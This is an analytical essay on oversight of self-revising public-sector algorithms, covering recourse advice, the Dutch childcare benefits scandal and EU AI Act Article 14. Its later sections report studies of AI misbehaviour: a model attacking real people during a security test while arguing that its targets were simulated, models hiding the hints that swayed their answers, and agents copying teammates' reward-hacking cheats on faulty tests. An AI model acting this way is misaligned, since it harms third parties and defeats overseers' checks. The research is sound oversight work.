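In *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) tested standard advice on how to reverse an algorithm's decision, using data on German credit, small business loans in California and pupils at two Portuguese schools. With logistic regression, between 46% and 71% of the advice failed after the model changed.

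Researchers in this field have usually chosen their own model changes, which makes their results hard to compare. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, instead tested every method against the same changes. They trained five small neural networks on each of four datasets and produced 200 altered versions of each network, for example by adding data, flipping some labels or choosing a different architecture. Standard advice failed in 32% of cases on breast cancer data, 40% on wine quality and 41% on diabetes data. It failed most often, in 48% of cases, on a credit dataset called HELOC, which is the closest of the four to a public decision.

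| Study | Data | What changed | Standard advice that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawal and colleagues | Bail | Year | 98% |
| Rawal and colleagues | Schools | Country | 66% |
| Rawal and colleagues | German credit | Corrected records | 4% |
| Upadhyay and colleagues | German credit | Corrected records | 46% |
| Upadhyay and colleagues | Business loans | Period | 69% |
| Upadhyay and colleagues | Schools | School | 71% |
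| Kostrzewa and Zięba | HELOC credit | Average of eight kinds of change | 48% |

All the rows except the last are for logistic regression. The two German credit results differ widely, even though both studies used the same type of model, method of generating advice and kind of correction. The failure rate evidently depends on details of the set-up, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate for a real agency.

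The experiments also didn't follow real applicants, and they compared an original model with one replacement at a time. An algorithm that revises itself every night would go through about 180 versions in six months, and it is unclear from these results whether the changes would largely cancel out or add up.

### Different decisions from equally accurate versions

An update can also reverse a decision about someone even if nothing about them has changed. Training a neural network starts from random numbers. When Kostrzewa and Zięba retrained their networks on the same data with different starting numbers, an average of 4.6% of decisions on test cases changed across four datasets. Resampling the training data changed 4.9% of them.

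Overall accuracy barely reveals how many decisions change between versions. The five original networks for the HELOC data differed only in their starting numbers, and their accuracy, averaged over good and bad credit risks, lay between 72.7% and 73.5%. In an agency that decides 10,000 cases, changing 4.6% of decisions would affect about 460 people. If the two versions were equally accurate, half of those changes would correct mistakes and half would introduce them, so about 230 people would get a wrong decision where the earlier version had been right.

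One night of self-revision would probably change fewer decisions than complete retraining. Small random adjustments to the networks' weights changed just under 1% of decisions. At that rate, about 95 of the 10,000 people would still get a different decision.

An accurate explanation can conceal this kind of luck. The agency might truthfully tell a refused applicant that her income was too low for the version that assessed her, without mentioning that an equally accurate version would have accepted her. The agency could find such cases by training several versions and comparing their decisions. If the versions disagree about an applicant, she has a good argument for having a person make a new decision.

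### The price of advice that lasts

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes growing research on advice that stays valid after a model is retrained. Upadhyay and colleagues developed the first method, ROAR, which assumes that retraining will change the model's weights by no more than a set amount. ROAR finds the update within that limit that would most undermine the current advice, adjusts the advice to withstand it, and repeats both steps until the advice stops changing. For the applicant in the invented example, such a method might recommend one fewer missed payment and one fewer move.

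With logistic regression, ROAR raised the share of advice that still worked after the model changed from 54% to 94% on the German credit data, from 31% to 98% on the business loans and from 29% to 67% on the Portuguese schools. The changes it recommended ranged from slightly smaller than those in the standard advice to about three times as large.

Some newer methods do better. One, called RobX, looks for advice that still works when the applicant's details vary slightly. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's tests, at least 99.4% of its advice survived every kind of change on every dataset. But on the HELOC data, the changes it recommended were about 2.2 times as large as those in the standard advice, or 3.1 times in its stricter setting. A person who could manage the smaller change might give up on the larger one.

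Studies agree less about how demanding ROAR's advice is. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024), which presents a competing method, found that ROAR could ask for changes up to 30 times as large as those its own method required, and judged ROAR's advice impractical. When *RecourseBench* (2026) tried to reproduce ROAR's published figures, 36 of 72 came within 15% of the originals. It generally reproduced the survival rates, but often could not reproduce one of the measures of how demanding the changes were.

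These methods also depend on predicting the kind of update. One method in Kostrzewa and Zięba's comparison is designed to keep advice valid after small changes to a network's weights. On the breast cancer data, 94% of its advice stayed valid after such changes, but only 11% did after retraining from new starting numbers. An agency can't design durable advice for an algorithm that may change in any way. If changes were limited to a range approved in advance, the agency would at least know what its advice has to withstand.

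The lender could instead promise that the old rule will still apply. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, suggested that organisations could agree by contract to give people the better result if they met the stated terms within a set period. The lender would then accept the applicant when she returned, because she would score 5 under the rule it had explained to her.

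If the economy suddenly worsened, a bank that kept every promise could make so many bad loans that it failed. Ferrario and Loi would therefore let the bank set an expiry date on its promises, or publish the conditions under which they lapse, such as a large movement in an economic index. The bank could also state how likely it is to keep its word. In their example, it expects to do so in 90% of cases normally and 70% in specified circumstances, and offers no guarantee in others. An applicant could consider those odds before spending a year following the advice.

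Another proposal is to add past advice to the training data, labelled with the promised result, so that the new model learns to keep most of the old promises. This is simple, but it adds records of people who do not yet exist, and it can't guarantee that any particular promise will be kept.

Keeping its promises is less likely to bankrupt a public authority than a bank, but the authority has a stronger duty to treat like cases alike. If it honoured old advice, two claimants with identical records could get different decisions on the same day. Governments already accept this when they change a benefit and protect existing claimants for a time. A fraud unit could hardly do the same, because if it promised not to inspect anyone who met certain conditions, fraudsters could meet those conditions to avoid inspection.

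Advice may also fail because people follow it. Suppose a lender tells thousands of applicants to close unused credit cards, and they do so without becoming better at repaying loans. An algorithm that learns from their repayments will stop treating closed cards as a good sign. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) sets a strict standard under which anyone whose changes would have satisfied the original model must also satisfy the updated one, however much of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice.

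Freezing the algorithm would not remove every risk, because people's circumstances change too. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) proves that advice tailored to one person and carried out later can be guaranteed to be the best available only if no outside influence on that person is random. Still, freezing the algorithm would have prevented the lender's second refusal.

### Stated reasons and real reasons

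The lender's explanation is easy to check because anyone with the old rule can recalculate the score. An agency that uses an AI agent built on a language model may instead rely on reasons the model writes. Those reasons can sound sensible even if they did not produce the decision.

To test whether a model explains its decisions truthfully, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

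Young ran the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. A newer model from the makers of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate, so low rates are probably not inevitable.

Hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people had one of the lowest acknowledgement rates, at 53.9%. This is worrying for public offices because their files often contain other people's opinions. Suppose a caseworker writes that she doesn't trust a claimant, and the agent refuses the claim, citing a missing document. The document may be missing, but the agent might not have refused the claim over it without the caseworker's remark. If the claimant then supplied the document, the agent could refuse the claim again for another reason.

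A search for key phrases found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. Part of this gap may exist because answers to multiple-choice questions are short. But a claimant normally receives the final answer, so an agency that uses such a model should keep the working notes for auditors and judges.

These percentages are rough. Young reports that three ways of grading the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Quiz questions also differ from benefit claims, and the models did not revise themselves between questions. If an agent stores memories, something it recorded months earlier might influence it as a hint would, even though nobody planted it.

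### Asking a model what it would do

Questioning the model separately does not solve the problem either. During a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test of its hacking abilities in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked people unconnected with the test. The institute itself called the incident serious but said it caused no real-world harm (AISI, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 runs.

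During the test, the model had described its targets as simulated characters. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this belief explained the attack. The researchers recreated the situation without access to the real internet, starting from a summary of the model's work just before a key step. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, all indicating that the target was a real person outside the test or that the model was on the real internet. In some runs they let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it about the target.

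With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the limits of the test. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and conduct in just three models. The seventh model, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, did not attack, perhaps partly because it suspected that the researchers were testing it.

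Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the target was simulated. They listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid, and every invalid argument they found supported carrying on with the task. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at finishing the task, but say their evidence about its cause is indirect. Anthropic saw something similar in a separate incident, where the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

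The findings come from a cybersecurity test, which is very different from deciding benefits claims, and the researchers do not claim that their results apply elsewhere. But the findings do undermine one obvious way of auditing an AI agent, which is to ask it how it would behave. Suppose an auditor asks the benefits agency's agent whether it would ever count a claimant's address against her, and it answers no. That answer doesn't show how the agent decides claims. To find that out, the auditor should give the agent pairs of files that differ only in the address and compare the results.

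Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without the model's written reasoning, although they do not know how to verify it. They also warn that invalid reasoning can mislead a monitor. In Anthropic's separate incident, the company's monitoring system would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning seemed to justify it. An auditor should therefore treat an agent's reasoning as a lead to follow up, like a statement from a witness with a stake in the outcome.

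### Models that people can read

Some models, like the lender's two weights, are simple enough for the rule itself to serve as the explanation. Researchers call such models inherently interpretable. They largely solve the problem of explaining decisions accurately, as long as the agency keeps the version it used, because nobody has to guess what the algorithm did.

Advice from a readable model can still expire. The lender's rule was readable, but its advice failed, as did nearly all the advice from the logistic regression on Rawal and colleagues' bail data. Still, a readable model makes an update much easier to explain. The lender could publish the old and new weights side by side and warn everyone whose advice no longer works. If it fits a standard logistic regression to the same data twice, it should get the same weights, so nobody's result depends on random starting numbers.

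Simpler models can make more mistakes, which is the usual objection to them, but the size of the gap depends on the data. On the bail data, the logistic regression was 94% accurate, while several more complex models reached at least 99%. On the original German credit data, it was 71% accurate, compared with 68% and 66% for the two neural networks and 74% for the best model. An agency should therefore measure how much accuracy it would lose on its own cases by using a readable model before it rejects one.

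A scoring rule cannot read a medical report or a tenancy agreement, so an agency could use a language model to extract the facts from such documents, then apply a readable rule to those facts to make the decision. The language model might still misread a document, but the claimant could see which facts it had extracted and correct any errors.

### Testing explanations on real cases

An agency could test the accuracy of its explanations on a sample of past decisions. For each one, an auditor would rerun the stored version of the algorithm, changing only the factor that the explanation names, and see whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. She would then vary factors that the explanation leaves out, such as the caseworker's remark. If one of those reverses the decision, the explanation has missed something important. If the algorithm is a language model whose answers vary between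 runs, she would need to repeat each test many times.

To find out how long its advice stays valid, the agency would have to record the advice and count how many people followed it and were refused anyway. Laboratory tests can help it choose a method beforehand. Kostrzewa and Zięba want researchers to report how much each update changes a model's decisions, how many people receive no usable advice, and how much people would have to change to follow the advice. Their benchmark leaves out the time people need to follow advice and the characteristics they cannot change, both of which would matter a great deal to a claimant.

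None of these experiments used a public algorithm that revises itself, so an agency that uses one would have to produce the evidence. If 95% of the people who followed its advice succeeded six months later, the fact that advice can expire would be a minor objection. If the figure were closer to the 52% that Kostrzewa and Zięba found for standard advice on the HELOC data, the agency should not give advice without promising to honour it.

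## Can human reviewers notice and correct what the algorithm does?

An agency that cannot trust its algorithm's explanations can still have officials check the algorithm's decisions. The EU's AI Act sets out what human reviewers should be able to do.

### What Article 14 expects

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider can build safeguards into the system, list measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

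- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to spot anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which is called automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

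A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law may waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the act names, and they know of no earlier EU law that names one. They see a mismatch in who is responsible for it, because the provider must make awareness possible but the bias occurs in the organisation using the system, whose main duty is to choose overseers with the necessary skills and competence. The duty is also hard to enforce, because proving that an official relied too heavily on a system requires knowing what she should have decided, which in many cases nobody knows.

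At a benefits agency, a reviewer would need at least five things to do this job properly:

- **Time.** An official with 70 files to check in a seven-hour day has six minutes for each.
- **Information.** She needs the claimant's documents and the reason the algorithm picked out the case.
- **Competence.** She has to know the law and the kinds of mistake the algorithm makes.
- **Authority.** She must be able to overrule the algorithm without damaging her own career.
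- **Knowledge of what has changed since yesterday.** Otherwise she will be looking for the mistakes of an earlier version.

Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and does not expressly require anyone to tell reviewers about an update. An experienced reviewer may have learned that the algorithm mistakes lodgers for partners. If an overnight update fixes that error but makes the algorithm misread the income of seasonal workers, and nobody tells her, her experience will lead her to check the wrong files.

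### Evidence from offices and experiments

The 41 policy documents that Green surveyed take three approaches. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasize the deciding official's discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word. On his reading of the research, none of the three is likely to protect people from an algorithm's mistakes, so the policies lend legitimacy to faulty systems.

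People sometimes trust algorithms too much and sometimes override them for the worse. Police officers in London judged the matches of a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often overrule risk scores, but mostly to detain people whom the software recommended releasing, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green also cites an exception in Allegheny County, where staff who screened reports of child abuse overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

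In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested professionals. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The team used the results to train two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" kind ignored both characteristics.

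The researchers then asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of these applicants. Some had advice from a generic model, some from a fair one, and some had none. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Those with the generic model were told that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the discriminatory advice. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias.

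The advice still changed who was chosen. Without it, the professionals favoured women. The fair model's advice removed this preference, and the generic model's advice led them to discriminate against women. So reviewers who often ignore an algorithm can still pass on its bias, because a slight but consistent influence adds up over thousands of choices. The warning, which resembles the awareness that Article 14 is meant to encourage, did not prevent this. The tasks were artificial and the sums small, but in later interviews participants raised two problems that also occur in real offices. They wanted guidance on when to override the algorithm, and they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

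HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview. They received simulated advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, and their choices mirrored the bias. One remedy reduced it by 13%, which presumably left most of it in place.

Practice may not help much either. In an experiment that researchers described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. If people struggle to learn the weaknesses of an algorithm that stays the same, they will probably do worse with one that changes.

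A reviewer who overrides an algorithm's yes-or-no decisions reduces the number of mistakes only if more than half of her overrides fall on wrong decisions. If an algorithm decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong, a reviewer who overrides 100 decisions at random will correct about 10 mistakes and spoil about 90 correct decisions, so the number of mistakes rises to about 180. To reduce it, her overrides must fall on wrong decisions more than five times as often as random ones would, because only a tenth of the decisions are wrong.

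### How the Dutch model chose families

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the best-known case in which officials checked an algorithm's selections by hand. The state pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and can later reclaim it. From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits branch of the tax authority used a risk classification model to decide which applications for childcare and housing allowances its staff should examine.

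The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament from the junior finance minister, Van Huffelen, describes the procedure. Each month, before the allowances were paid, the model gave every pending application a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2. Staff examined as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for. The agency held back payment on new applications until staff had finished, sometimes for months.

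The model was self-learning in a limited sense. Staff chose the indicators, such as income, having a partner, and the distance between home and nursery. They gave the model thousands of applications that earlier checks had found correct or incorrect, and from these it calculated the thresholds and the weight of each indicator. Later, the results of checks on applications the model had selected became new examples, which changed the weights and caused some indicators to drop out.

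The same kind of loop misled the benefits agency with two districts, though the Dutch agency also used some randomly chosen applications, which would have reduced the problem. The Dutch system seems closer to a model that staff retrain than to one that rewrites itself unattended. In this letter, Van Huffelen did not tell parliament who, if anyone, approved each new set of weights.

The examples were unreliable. Van Huffelen acknowledged that staff wrongly cut allowances when parents did not send in papers or the agency failed to record them properly. If those cases went back into the model as incorrect applications, it would have learned to pick out people who had trouble with paperwork.

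### What the reviewers saw

The officials who examined the selected applications knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection, and tested each application against the law. They could not defer to a score they had not seen, which protected them from one kind of automation bias. But they also could not look for the likely mistake or judge whether the model's selection was sensible. An official who handled a long run of files from single parents without Dutch nationality could not tell whether the pattern came from the applicants or from the model.

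The law they applied was harsh. Until late 2019, an official could stop a childcare allowance and reclaim the money because some information was missing or the parents had not paid a small part of their own contribution. An official analysis of the period from 2014 to 2019, *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, counts 80,009 people whom the model selected, 20,022 of them for childcare. These are the results of the 26,054 childcare checks:

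| Result of the check | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance stopped | 10,181 | 39% |
| Allowance reduced | 6,155 | 24% |
| No change | 7,866 | 30% |
| Allowance raised | 1,813 | 7% |

On average, a check cut an allowance of €9,971 by €4,488. In 6,699 of the cases where the allowance stopped, staff had asked for documents but sent no reminder. Almost two-thirds of the model's selections led to a cut, but under such strict rules a cut did not show that a family had claimed money it should not have had. A manager could have mistaken the table for proof that the model worked.

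### How many families, and how much was the model's fault?

Heikkilä writes in Politico that there were tens of thousands of victims and that the authorities used a self-learning algorithm to spot fraud. Amnesty International called its 2021 report on the scandal *Xenophobic Machines*. Official findings support part of these accounts.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that using nationality as an indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. It published this finding in July 2020 in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Applicants without Dutch nationality got a higher score, while dual nationals with Dutch nationality counted as Dutch. Nationality alone could never get an application selected, and it mattered less over the years as the model received more correct applications from foreigners. Staff removed it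 from the childcare model in October 2018. Another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, was still linked to nationality because it showed how long someone had been in the country.

The model contributed much less to the harm than popular accounts suggest. Of the 80,009 people it selected, 5,439 are recognised victims of the scandal, including 4,451 of those selected for childcare. The model did not necessarily cause these people's problems, and it never selected most of the scandal's victims. Other families came under suspicion through investigations into organised fraud, in which officials also used nationality unlawfully.

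The agency later compared 1,200 applications selected by the model with 1,200 from other checks, under the supervision of two outside professors. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) found no sign that officials had treated the model's selections more harshly. When childcare applicants had not fully answered a request for documents, staff sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases from the model and 14 of 197 from the comparison group. The comparison for housing allowances failed because the group chosen for it was unsuitable. The study did not test whether the model had picked the right people.

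These findings suggest that the model's main effect was to determine who faced a harsh procedure. Better reviewers could have spared many families, but they could not have made the selection fair, because they saw only the families the model had selected.

The parliamentary inquiry concluded that the tool was originally meant to find applications likely to contain errors, and that in practice the agency confused errors with fraud. Heikkilä's description of it as a tool for spotting fraud is therefore also only partly right.

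### How the Dutch obtained an account

The deputy ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator in 2013, the model's first year. After hearing the agency's explanation, he concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect. The model ran for another six years, and the full account emerged slowly:

- **2017:** After a tip, the data protection authority asked about nationality. The tax authority replied that it did not use nationality to select childcare applicants for extra checks.
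- **2019:** The head of the benefits branch admitted that the tax authority's answers had been incorrect or incomplete. The regulator's staff visited the agency, took statements and inspected its systems.
- **2020:** The regulator published its findings, and the agency abandoned the model for good because it did not comply with data protection law.
- **2021:** The cabinet resigned over the wider scandal in January. In November, the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). A member of parliament demanded to see the model, and Van Huffelen sent an explanation and more than 70 documents, saying that it was impossible to hand over the software itself.
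- **2022:** Her successor corrected the record in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022). The agency had also passed risk scores to teams investigating fraud, contrary to what parliament had heard four months earlier.
- **2024:** A parliamentary inquiry found that the model lacked any statistical correction for bias and had led to unequal treatment.

The courts helped less than one might expect. Only 334 of about 93,000 selections led to an appeal. The highest administrative court accepted the strict reading of the childcare law for years, until October 2019.

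All three of Bovens's stages eventually took place, including the consequences. Outsiders started them by asking about the system as a whole. The officials who checked individual files lacked the information to do this, and it was not their job.

### Machines that outrun their operators

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that human control of machines could fail because people are slow. People can in theory criticise what a machine does, but their criticism may come long after it could do any good, just as a driver may react only after the car has hit the wall.

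Wiener thought that lack of information was as dangerous as lack of power. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. The operator of a machine may likewise have a working switch but "not know, until too late, when to turn it off". A stop button like the one Article 14 mentions does not solve this problem.

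His argument holds when people need longer to notice a problem, understand it and act than the machine needs to do lasting damage. This is plainly true of trading programs and may be true of software that balances a power grid. The Dutch model, however, ran once a month, and an official examined every selected application before the agency paid any new or increased amount, so speed was not the problem there.

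Another of Wiener's examples fits the Dutch case better. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Anyone could have counted the unsold bottles in the meantime, but even a slow machine can do great damage if nobody checks its output.

Self-modification extends Wiener's worry to slow decisions, because the rule behind them can change too fast for anyone to follow. He observed that a draughts program could learn to beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours. If analysts need 30 days to understand a version and the algorithm changes every night, the version will be 30 versions old by the time they understand it. That may not matter if the changes are tiny, but the analysts can't know this without comparing the versions.

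### Reviewing samples, changes and patterns

People can keep an algorithm under control without catching each mistake as it happens. Green defines human oversight as judgement at the moment of a specific decision, so his evidence has little bearing on officials who study many decisions afterwards. Article 14 allows this kind of review, since it also provides for overseers to monitor a system for anomalies.

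Reviewers can examine a random sample thoroughly instead of glancing at everything. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims a month and a fault affects 1% of them. Spending three minutes on every claim would take 500 hours, while spending an hour on each of 300 random claims would take 300 hours. If a fraction *p* of claims has the fault and reviewers always recognise it, their chance of finding it in a random sample of *n* claims is about 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which here is 95%. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance is still 78%. But the sample would contain only about three of the 100 affected claims, so the agency would have to search for the rest.

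Reviewers can also check changes to the algorithm before a new version takes over. The agency can run the new version on yesterday's claims and list those where the decision differs. At the rate Kostrzewa and Zięba found for small adjustments, the list would contain about 95 of 10,000 claims, which would take about 16 hours to review at ten minutes each. The list would show reviewers what had changed, which they could not learn from the normal flow of cases. It would also give an official something concrete to check before validating a change, as some courts require.

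Neither method would reveal every unfair selection, because each visit in the two-district example might look reasonable on its own, and so might each Dutch file. Someone has to compare the people selected with everyone else. When Dutch officials finally did so, they found that 86% of childcare allowance recipients had a partner, but only 23% of those selected did, according to the *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. Some of this difference may be innocent, since people on low incomes receive the largest allowances. But the figures would have given the agency a reason to investigate in 2014, and parliament did not get the analysis until 2022. Van Huffelen conceded that the agency had evaluated the model's technical performance and yield without thinking enough about its purpose and overall results.

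Review of this kind needs people with statistical training and access to all the decisions, so the agency cannot simply add it to a caseworker's duties. It also protects groups better than individuals, so a parent whose allowance has stopped still needs an official who can look at her papers and change the decision. Officials had more information under the new selection method that the Dutch agency tried on 500 housing applications in 2021. The method used fixed criteria instead of learned weights, and officials knew why an application had been selected and told the applicant.

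The reviewers need checking too. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre's study, recommends monitoring the outcomes of decisions made with AI and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. An agency could go further and slip invented claims with known mistakes into the reviewers' work, adding new kinds of mistake whenever the algorithm changed. If the reviewers caught only 12 out of 40, the agency could not honestly tell a parliament that human oversight kept the algorithm under control.

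## Do limits set in advance hold once the algorithm changes?

If reviewers miss many of an algorithm's mistakes, the limits approved before deployment matter more. An FDA change plan, or the changes a provider documents under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, covers one product and the updates its maker expects. But problems can also come from another company's update, from behaviour that changes without any update, or from a change to the test.

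### An approved update that upsets another system

CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. Each has passed its own conformity assessment, and the output of one feeds into the next:

- System A estimates each patient's risk of death or serious complications before surgery.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic during the operation, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
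- System C monitors patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they get worse. It has tighter alarm thresholds for A's high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients, to spare nurses false alarms.
- System D helps staff allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's figures.

A's vendor then recalibrates A on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The approved plan covers this update, so on its own it is probably not a substantial modification. But a high-risk rating now covers a different group of patients from the one B's and C's vendors assumed when they tested their products, so C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

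As an invented example, suppose the update moves 200 elderly patients from high to low risk, and 20 of them deteriorate after surgery. If C detects 90% of such patients with tight thresholds and 70% with loose ones, it would have raised the alarm for 18 of them before the update and 14 afterwards. A's accuracy figures could improve in the same month. A's vendor could show that it followed its plan, C's vendor that it changed nothing, and the hospital that it bought properly assessed products. Testing all four systems together might catch the problem, but each vendor has assessed only its own. The FDA asks a maker how its planned changes affect one another, but that doesn't help if C's vendor never hears that A has changed.

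*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure in real software similar to the one in CERRE's imaginary hospital. The researchers had language models repeatedly edit small programs that check whether a user may carry out an action. The original program looked up the user's permission every time. One way to save work was to remember the answer and look again only when a version number on the user's digital pass changed. The programs that did less work passed every test. The researchers then changed the surrounding service so that someone further up could withdraw a permission without altering that number.

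After the surroundings changed, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised allowed actions they should have blocked. The original programs still worked correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to leave permitted work undone instead, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. Whether the change was harmless or dangerous depended on which shortcuts earlier updates had introduced, and no test written before the change could have distinguished the harmless shortcuts from the dangerous ones.

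### Behaviour that spreads without an update

An AI agent's behavior can also change without an update. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, four-fifths of them on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not do the task properly. Honest agents failed the test or reported the fault, while cheating agents usually made their programs return the wrong answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

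Some agents worked alone. Others worked in teams and could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, in which software had marked every program that passed the tests as accepted. These results for GPT-5.6 Luna come from several of the experiments:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
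| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The AI reviewer had rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the file for others to read.

In several experiments, Vaid planted the same cheat, taken from a real agent's work, and changed one thing at a time, such as the label. Vaid fixed the sample sizes, predictions and analysis in advance. Language models rather than people checked the suspected cheats, without knowing which condition an agent had been in.

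Every model's weights stayed fixed. This matters for advance approval because an assessor who tested one agent alone would have recorded a cheating rate of 7%, and a log of model versions would have shown no change when the rate rose to 94%. One sentence could make a large difference. When lone agents read that the software would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence.

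The habit sometimes carried over to new tasks. Within one conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%, not much above 32%. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but none cheated on the second problem.

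Susceptibility also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem, so the rates may be quite different for office work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a large group of agents. The strength of the effect is unclear, because the agents probably would not have found the message board involved unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

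Suppose a benefits office uses ten agents to process housing claims, and its software accepts a file only if it contains a landlord's registration number. Some landlords have no number. If one agent makes up a number and the software accepts the file, the other nine can read that file and do the same. To catch this, the office would have to treat the shared files as part of the system and test the agents together.

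Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. Warnings from honest agents also help if they come before the software accepts the cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the software had already marked it as accepted.

### When the test changes as well

The evaluator that chooses between a self-improving system's possible updates is often another language model. Gong and colleagues call changes in its criteria "evaluator drift". If developers revise an evaluator using outputs it approved earlier, it may become worse at detecting the faults in those outputs, and the scores can then improve while the system gets worse.

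In an invented example, an evaluator estimates how many of an agency's decision letters contain a serious error. It reports 4% in January. By June both the program that writes the letters and the evaluator have changed, and the figure is 3%. The agency can find out what happened by having each evaluator score both versions:

| | January's evaluator | June's evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| January's program | 4% | 2% |
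| June's program | 6% | 3% |

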